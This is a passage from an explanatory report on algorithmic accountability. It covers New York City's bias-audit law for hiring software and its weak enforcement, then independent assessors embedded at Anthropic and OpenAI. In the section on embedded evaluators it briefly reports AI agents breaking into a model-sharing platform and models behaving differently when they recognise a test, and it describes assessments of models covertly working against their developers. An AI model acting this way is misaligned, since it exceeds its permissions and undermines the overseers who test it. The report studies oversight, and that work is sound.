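Liability may also discourage people from writing things down. An engineer who knows that a court may read her notes might tell a colleague about her worries over career gaps instead of recording them. Automatic logs avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's candour, but they don't record anyone's reasons. The AI Act requires signed test reports, which makes it harder to leave testing undocumented but can't ensure that the people who sign them record every doubt.

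## A mandatory audit law in practice: hiring tools in New York City

The EU's rules for hiring software will not bind employers before December 2027, so nobody can yet say how well they work. New York City's narrower Local Law 144 has been in force since July 2023. Employers that screen job applicants with certain kinds of software must have it independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Researchers and state auditors have since examined what employers published and how the city enforced the law, so there is more evidence about this disclosure duty than about most others.

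### What employers must do

The text of New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) imposes three main duties:

- An independent auditor must have tested the software no more than a year before the employer uses it.
- The employer must first post a summary of the latest audit on its website, with the date when it began using the software.
- At least ten business days beforehand, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the software, and which qualifications and characteristics the software will assess.

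Candidates can also ask in writing what type of data the employer collects for the software, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them. The notice must let candidates request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. A first violation costs up to $500, and later ones cost $500 to $1,500 each. Each day an employer uses unaudited software counts as a separate violation. Candidates keep any existing right to sue for discrimination, but the law gives them no new right to sue over a missing audit or notice.

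The law covers only software that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. In its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), DCWP limited this to cases where the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. If the insurer that rejected the claims handler were in New York, the law would cover its software, because nobody who scores below 70 reaches a recruiter. The law would not cover the same software if recruiters read every CV and gave the score the same weight as experience. The research institute Data & Society objected in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that a draft of the rule defined the covered tools too narrowly.

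### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, meaning the share of its applicants who move forward, and divides it by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 28% ÷ 40% = 0.70.

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination. In the example, the software would have needed to select 32 women to meet it. The ratio does not reflect how many people applied. With 100 men and 100 women, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100 if the software treated both groups alike. With 1,000 of each, the ratio would still be 0.70, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

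Auditors must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. They do not have to examine age, disability or time spent caring for relatives. A penalty for career gaps would show up in the audit only if it noticeably lowered the selection rate of one of the listed groups, such as women.

If software scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates how many in each group score above the median, the middle score of all applicants. Employers often set their cut-off elsewhere, so this calculation can hide a problem, as these invented figures show.

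| | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Score above the median of 55 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Score 70 or more | 30 | 18 | 0.60 |

An audit based on the median would show equal results for both sexes here, even though an employer with a cut-off of 70 would select far fewer women than men.

Local Law 144 itself does not penalize employers for a low impact ratio. DCWP's rule includes an example audit of software that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the software without breaking the audit law. The employer might still be breaking discrimination law, which other bodies enforce.

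### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents as a job seeker might. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students described the search as frustrating and often found nothing after clicking through more than a dozen pages. Some employers had put the documents in a footer or among privacy policies.

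These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may use no such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the law, or may be disobeying. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Researchers therefore can't calculate a compliance rate, because they don't know how many employers had to comply. When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that answered said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its software was not covered.

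Most of the employers in the study hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent by email.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.80, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of that rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had posted a report with ratios below 0.80 and removed it before the students began their search. The auditors' impressions suggest, but don't establish, that employers are more likely to publish an audit when the results are good.

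### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. Those organisations included about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to manage job applications, though the law would not cover all of that software.

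In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.80. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier finding of nine in 386, which counted ratios rather than audits. If an audit contains 20 independent ratios, each with a 3% chance of falling below 0.80, there is a 46% chance that at least one will. All the low ratios involved race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

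Some low ratios mean very little because the groups are tiny. In another of DCWP's worked examples, an employer selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids misleading figures, but makes the audits least informative about the smallest minorities. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

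Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and several audits lacked this information for most applicants. Suppose software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 30% (45 of 150) and the ratio would be 0.60. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave the necessary figures, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the share fell to 28%.

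The rule allows audits to use "test data" instead of data from real applicants when an employer has too little data of its own, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the audit can't show how the software treats anybody.

Even an audit that uses real data may reveal little about the employer that posts it, because employers that use the same software can pool their data.

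| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Pooled | 80 of 200 | 70 of 200 | 0.88 |

Employer B can publish the pooled figure, and readers often cannot tell how much of the data came from that employer. Pooling can also hide differences between jobs. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

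Companies nevertheless made sweeping claims about their results. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its "candidate screening features are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not seem to include the number of applicants in each group.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which performs many of the audits the law requires and would gain from stricter enforcement.

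DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance, as *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) notes. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication. Nobody has established that all 17 broke the law. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The city was therefore missing problems among companies that had at least tried to comply, and neither review could detect companies that had published nothing.

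The agency depended mainly on complaints, which were hard to make. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline posing as complainants, most of their calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Mayuga (2025), who then ran DCWP, had told the City Council that June, in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, that the agency had received few complaints. The test calls make that small number poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. She also said that DCWP had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task. She described its method as an "education-first approach".

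Sources disagree about whether DCWP had to wait for complaints. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement is allowed. The law lets the city's lawyers bring proceedings and doesn't require a complaint first, which favours the Comptroller's reading. It doesn't specify how the agency should find software that an employer has not disclosed.

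DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other changes, it agreed to handle complaints better and review published audits more thoroughly. It refused to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the possible violations that the Comptroller had found. Its reforms should therefore help it check employers that publish audits more than they help it find employers that don't.

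Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money and staff, and a division for research and data analysis. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The council also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, in *Local Law 25* (2026). It is not clear whether any of this has yet led to a fine under Local Law 144, and in August DCWP's page on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* mentioned no change to the 2023 rule.

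### Why employers can stay silent

The insurer's case shows how the law can fail without anyone openly defying it. The insurer decides for itself whether the law applies, and its lawyers conclude that the software is not covered because recruiters are told to treat the score as one factor among several. The law firm Fisher Phillips confirms in *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes* that employers fall outside the law if human managers play the predominant role in decisions. The insurer does not have to report its conclusion to anyone, even if its recruiters go on rejecting everyone who scores below 70.

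An employer that publishes nothing looks the same as one that uses no hiring software. Its applicants receive no notice, so they have no reason to suspect that a program scored them or to complain. DCWP is unlikely to investigate without a complaint, so compliance with a disclosure law enforced this way depends on the goodwill of the companies it regulates.

Suppose the insurer does pay for an audit, and the women's ratio is 0.70. Publishing the audit would give rejected women evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. If the insurer keeps it secret, the worst outcome under Local Law 144 is a fine, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 for a year of daily violations.

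A hypothetical example shows how an employer might weigh these costs. An audit costs $20,000, the fine for a full year of violations is $500,000, and the chance that DCWP detects and punishes them is 2%. Publishing a poor ratio raises the chance of a lawsuit costing $2 million by five percentage points, while publishing a good one adds no legal risk.

| | Employer with a good ratio | Employer with a poor ratio |
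|---|---|---|
| Audit | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Added legal risk from publishing | $0 | 5% × $2 million = $100,000 |
| Total cost of complying | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Expected fine for silence | 2% × $500,000 = $10,000 | 2% × $500,000 = $10,000 |
| Chance of detection needed to make complying cheaper | 4% | 24% |

At a 2% chance of detection, both employers save money by not publishing. If the chance rose to 10%, the expected fine would be $50,000, and the employer with the good ratio would publish but the other would not. Moderate enforcement could therefore produce a set of published audits that makes hiring software look fairer than it is. This fits the Cornell students' results but can't fully explain them, since about half of the audits in the later collection included a low ratio. However, a low ratio for a very small group may carry little legal risk.

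The legal risk is hard to estimate. Wright and colleagues argue that discrimination cases can cost far more than the city's fines. They cite iTutorGroup, which paid $365,000 in a federal settlement after its software automatically rejected older applicants. That is less than the theoretical maximum fine, but larger cases are under way. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026) describes a suit against a dominant supplier of personnel software that could have far-reaching consequences.

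Federal policy is moving in the opposite direction. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces the rules on disparate impact, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking those rules. They prohibit unjustified hiring practices that disadvantage a group, even unintentionally. If the rules become weaker, employers will have less to fear from publishing a bad ratio, but people harmed by their hiring tools will also be less able to use that ratio against them.

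### Which reforms would change the calculation

Reforms can make it more expensive for employers to withhold audit results or less expensive to publish them. The table applies several proposals to the employer with the poor ratio, using the same invented figures.

| Reform | What it changes | Effect on this employer |
|---|---|---|
| Cover all software that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer uses the result | Chance of detection | It can no longer claim that recruiters make the decision |
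| Require employers to register an audit before they use the software | Chance of detection | DCWP can look for software in use without an entry |
| Inspect employers without waiting for complaints | Chance of detection | At 25%, the expected fine is $125,000 and it publishes |
| Fine employers for each candidate they fail to notify | Size of the fine | At 2%, it publishes if the fine exceeds $6 million |
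| Limit lawsuits against employers that publish | Legal risk | If the risk falls by half, it publishes once detection reaches 14% |
| Let employers share the cost of an audit | Cost of the audit | Almost none, because the audit is a small part of the total |

Wright and colleagues recommend the broader definition, and Gerchick and colleagues propose registration before use. Registration works best with a broad definition, because an employer that considers itself exempt would not register.

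DCWP might be able to impose larger fines without a new law. Local Law 144 already treats a failure to notify a candidate as a separate violation. If DCWP counted one violation per candidate, an employer that failed to notify 10,000 candidates could owe $10 million at $1,000 each. Wright and colleagues consider the text unclear on whether violations are counted per applicant, per job posting or per system, so employers would probably contest such a fine.

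Limiting lawsuits is the most awkward of these reforms because it would encourage employers to publish audits but take evidence or compensation away from people the software had treated unfairly. Protecting only employers that correct the problem within a fixed period would be easier to defend. State bills that Fisher Phillips describes take the opposite approach by letting applicants sue both employers and the companies that develop and sell the software. This would give applicants a reason to look for violations. If applicants could also sue over missing audits, employers would risk a lawsuit by not publishing them.

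The law could also set a minimum ratio, as Wright and colleagues suggest. A poor result would then have a direct consequence, but employers would have even more reason to hide it. A minimum would therefore work only if DCWP could find the employers that publish nothing.

### What the law has achieved

Wright and colleagues defend the law despite these failures. They think it is most likely to change the industry by making employers measure what their software does, discuss it and consider whether they need it. They have some evidence for this, as one company told them it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York. Whether that helped applicants depends on how fairly the company's recruiters chose without the software. No law requires employers to publish the same ratios for decisions made by people alone, so a candidate who asks for a human review can't know whether she is improving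 her chances.

The law also created a body of auditing practice. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditing organisations, and the 116 audits show in detail what goes wrong when legislators don't specify the data, the cut-off or the format. Legislators elsewhere can now avoid these mistakes, which nobody had documented in 2021. The researchers' recommendations include testing for a wider range of discrimination, giving auditors better access to the software, and keeping old audits online. They have also published their dataset and code, which other researchers can use to analyse later audits.

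The published audits also helped hold the city agency, DCWP, to account, even though few applicants could find or understand them. Researchers at Cornell and the ACLU collected the audits and published lists of the employers. DCWP used these lists to choose companies to check, and the Comptroller then checked DCWP's work and obtained a promise of reforms. Nobody can say whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring, because employers did not have to publish the ratios in these audits before July 2023 and many still publish nothing.

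## Independent assessment of AI developers

A bias audit in New York covers one product and a few ratios. The companies that train the most capable AI models make much broader claims, for example that the risk of their models causing a catastrophe is low. Until recently, outsiders could not check these claims. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let independent assessors work inside the company, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, signed agreements to do something similar.

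In an early case, an outside evaluator gave readers details about a company's estimate that the company's public report had left out. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in that version. Its central estimate was just below two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, but readers learned only from METR's account how close to two that estimate was and how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

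### From mandate to follow-up

An assessment starts with a mandate, the question the assessor is to answer. METR had two: how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and whether the company's report had judged the resulting risks correctly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff on the work between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

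The assessor then needs criteria. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) want these to be specific enough for an auditor to say unambiguously whether the evidence meets each one. All of them have ties to an audit firm, BABL AI, and they draw on audits they carried out under New York's law. They distinguish such an audit, which ends in a result such as pass or fail, from a risk assessment, which may end in a list of concerns. METR's work was between the two, because METR could compare Anthropic's models with an early warning threshold but needed considerable judgement to say whether they had crossed it.

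Assessors can run tests themselves or check tests that the company has run. Lam and colleagues think the first method protects better against rubber-stamping. The second is cheaper for large jobs and spares assessors from judging the quality of their own tests. METR analysed Anthropic's data itself and estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on a combined set of benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. After eleven weeks inside the company, METR settled on about two but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

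METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic removed from the public report a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold details that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR for much of the argument.

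The last step in an assessment is to follow up on its findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and promised another if the published changes affected its opinion. Assessments should work this way, but Anthropic took part voluntarily.

### What each kind of access can show

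Suppose a regulator asks an assessor to check the vendor's claim that the CV-screening software has no serious bias against people with career gaps. How much the assessor can establish depends on what the vendor lets her see.

| Access | What she does | What she can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the software | Submits pairs of CVs that differ only in a gap | Whether a gap lowers the score, and by how much | Why it does, and whether the vendor knew |
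| Model internals | Traces how the software handles dates and searches for the CVs it treats worst | How the penalty arises, if the model is simple enough to follow | How often such CVs turn up in practice |
| Training data | Counts people with gaps among the examples of good claims handlers | A likely source of bias | Whether the finished software is biased |
| Staff and documents | Interviews engineers and reads test reports and emails | Whether the vendor noticed a problem and what it did | Anything that nobody wrote down or will talk about |

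Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access, meaning the ability to query the system. Because the answers come from the system itself, a bad result is clearly attributable to it, whereas skewed training data may or may not produce skewed scores. The vendor does not have to reveal its code or data. The same test also works on competing products, later versions and software not yet in use.

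Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test, which makes it clear how much evidence is enough. Suppose an assessor submits 400 pairs of CVs to hiring software, and the regulator defines serious bias as a gap that turns a pass into a fail in more than 5% of pairs. The regulator also accepts a 5% risk of wrongly overturning the legal presumption (all the figures are invented). If the law presumes that the software is fair, the assessor has to find at least 28 such failures to prove serious bias. If the law presumes that it is biased, the vendor has to show 12 or fewer to clear it. With any number from 13 to 27, the side with the burden of proof loses. Legislators can narrow this range by funding more tests, but they still have to decide who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive.

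Stephen Casper and colleagues had argued earlier in 2024, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that querying a model is not enough. An assessor with access to the model's internals can search systematically for inputs that make it fail, instead of relying on guesses. Knowing how the developer built and tested the model also helps the assessor decide where to look. Cen and Alur partly agree. They accept that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and that people seeking a legal remedy may need more than query access. But they doubt that auditors usually need access to the whole development process.

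Their view is more convincing for the screening software than for the most advanced models. The vendor's claim is about how a finished product treats CVs, and 400 pairs can largely settle it. OpenAI wants an assessor to check, among other things, that training gave its models no incentive to undermine their developers' control. An assessor who can only question the finished model can't verify a claim about how it was trained.

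Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the most serious risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, cites the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that testing the final version before release could not have caught a problem that arose so much earlier. Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends, but its point about timing applies regardless of who does the assessment. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes test results weaker evidence.

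### Independence and the comparison with financial audit

Assessors with all the access they need may still hold back criticism because they want another contract or fear a lawsuit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts part of this concern and requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate and to be financially and operationally independent of it. Financial auditing is a useful comparison because it has dealt with this problem for much longer.

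| Condition | Audit of a listed US company | Assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | The company, usually through its board | The company |
| Who pays? | The company, under rules on conflicts of interest | METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI; both companies supply free computing |
| What is the standard? | Published accounting and auditing standards | Mostly questions agreed case by case |
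| Who controls the text? | The auditor writes its own opinion | The assessor, but the company can have non-public information removed |
| Who checks the assessor? | A public oversight board | No equivalent body |
| Who must act on a bad result? | The company and its regulators have legal duties | Nobody outside the company |

The AI assessors are more financially independent of the companies they assess than financial auditors are. Lam and colleagues note that audited companies normally pay their auditors' fees, which is why the profession needs strict safeguards. They list several that AI auditing could copy, including a ban on selling other services to the same client, legal liability for false assurance, and auditors chosen by the government. METR still depends on the companies for access, without which it has little to publish.

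SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges believes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's two critical reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are some evidence that these ties haven't stopped it from criticising the company, but they don't answer the objection about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank has no power to remove its supervisors.

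Assessors also need legal protection to publish what they find. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes from the contracts that outside testers signed at the time. The contracts required OpenAI's written approval for publications and classed both the tester's own work and the contract's terms as OpenAI's confidential information. A tester who published an unwelcome result without approval could therefore face a claim for breach of contract, and one who stayed silent might not be free to explain why. Researchers with no contract may find that a company's terms of use forbid the tests they want to run. The EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal route to platforms' data, so they don't have to rely on the companies' goodwill.

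### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Several promises preceded the current arrangements. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised the same. Companies also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR access to its internal tools and systems. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and office space. They can use the tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators,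 including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a defined task instead of general access. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI had explained the reason for delays when it published its principles for assessors in September. It wants time to fix problems before the public hears of them, as *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because a published flaw can help attackers until it is fixed.

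| Assessor | Scope | Right to publish | Redaction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with access like an employee's | Yes, with no veto | Anthropic can remove non-public information; METR can disclose that it did | The first report appeared a week after the work ended |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, on whether models could covertly work against their developers | Two reports | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for one |
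| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, meaning training by reward | Yes | Confidential information | OpenAI can ask for one |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Yes, except results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for one |
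| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study of model internals to monitor and debug training | Findings as the work progresses | Confidential information | OpenAI can ask for one |

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work, and thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the four agreements, which OpenAI made voluntarily, but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Transluce, one of the assessors, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

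The new terms are still a clear improvement on the 2025 contracts. OpenAI has agreed to let assessors describe the conditions they work under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement. If OpenAI refuses Transluce access to something, Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. A refusal would therefore do some harm to OpenAI's reputation, but only if people read the report and care.

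### What the companies still decide

Both companies chose their assessors, and OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff, whom it can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate concerns, but OpenAI could use the same power to keep out a known critic. It also agreed the scope of each assessment in advance and decides whether to grant further access.

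Its rule on conversations with employees limits what Apollo can publish. If an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently, for example from system logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it could also make whether the public learns about a failure depend on how well OpenAI keeps records.

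The restriction on Transluce is more serious. It cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, though OpenAI will let it study at least one. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, Transluce's public report will have to leave out the models that matter most. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. The committee can question OpenAI's managers, but it is part of OpenAI's own organisation.

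Redaction can also make a report useless to anyone who wants to check it. An outside assessor can partly solve this by reading the unredacted report and judging the redactions. METR (2026) did this in its March review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI, assessing the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with the reasons given. If the assessor finds a redaction reasonable, readers have some assurance that the company has not simply hidden bad news.

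Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a more basic objection to keeping evidence private. She points out that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring it. Other researchers need to see the evidence to improve the methods. A financial auditor, by contrast, can keep a client's invoices private because everybody already agrees on how to count money.

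### Making assessment compulsory

Every arrangement so far depends on companies that could decline to renew it. California took a first step towards a public system in September 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes laws that provide for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors. De Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* explains that the laws do not yet subject any model to an audit, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that audits are now compulsory. The registry does not have to be fully working until 1 January 2029.

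A California bill, AB 1 or the ASSURE Act, would go further by stationing independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in the state legislature on 7 December 2026, with the speaker of the state assembly as co-author. The bill would also extend the state's AI rules, including the frontier AI law SB 53, to more companies and to the development of models, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). In *RTFB* (2026), Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill, assuming legislators fix its technical problems, and expects it to pass in similar form.

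The main argument for making independent assessment compulsory is that a company with something to hide is the least likely to invite an assessor such as METR. A cautious company that does so may also reveal more to competitors than they reveal to it. A law could put all companies in the same position. It could also stop them from choosing the assessor, setting the scope or ending the arrangement. The Digital Services Act provides a precedent by requiring very large online platforms to have an independent audit every year. Cen and Alur note that no auditor may do this for more than ten years in a row, and that a platform can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules.

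Making assessments compulsory would not prevent capture, in which assessors come to see things as the company does. Assessors who work with the same engineers for years may befriend them or hope for a job at the company. The ten-year limit is one defence, and OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Paying assessors from public funds and having a regulator select them would probably do more, because they could then criticise a company without risking their next assignment.

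Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's time. At a hypothetical and generous rate of $1 million a year, that time would cost $500,000, a small sum for a company that trains frontier models. Anthropic's staff also had to answer questions, prepare data and review the text for secrets, which may well have cost more than the expert's time. Smaller companies would find these costs harder to bear, so it matters how many of them AB 1 would cover.

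Trade secrets are a better reason for caution, since assessors who move between competitors could carry ideas with them, and safety evidence can reveal how to build a stronger model. These risks justify withholding some evidence from the public, but not from a regulator. EU law already works this way for credit scores, where a company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to an authority or court. An assessor could likewise give a regulator the full evidence and publish a shorter version. The regulator could then check whether the evidence supports the conclusions, which readers of the shorter version could not do, and order changes if it had the power.

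The shortage of qualified people is probably the hardest problem. Both companies' arrangements include METR, and few other groups have comparable experience. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that assessors' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Her company is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation. If a law suddenly required dozens of assessments, companies might hire consultants who could complete a checklist but not recognise a dangerous model. The public would then get the kind of certificates O'Neill warned about, which record that an audit took place but give little evidence of whom to trust.

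Legislators could start with questions that auditors already know how to answer, such as whether a company ran the tests it reported, whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and whether managers received the warnings that staff sent. An auditor with access to records and employees can answer each of these with a yes or no. Whether a model is safe enough to release is still a matter of expert judgement, and if a law required a pass or fail on that question now, the result would depend mostly on which assessor the company chose.

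## Turning developers' safety promises into legal duties

California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers of advanced AI models to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. The companies had already promised to do much of this voluntarily. No legislature has yet specified how safe a model must be before its developer may use or release it.

### Promises without a penalty

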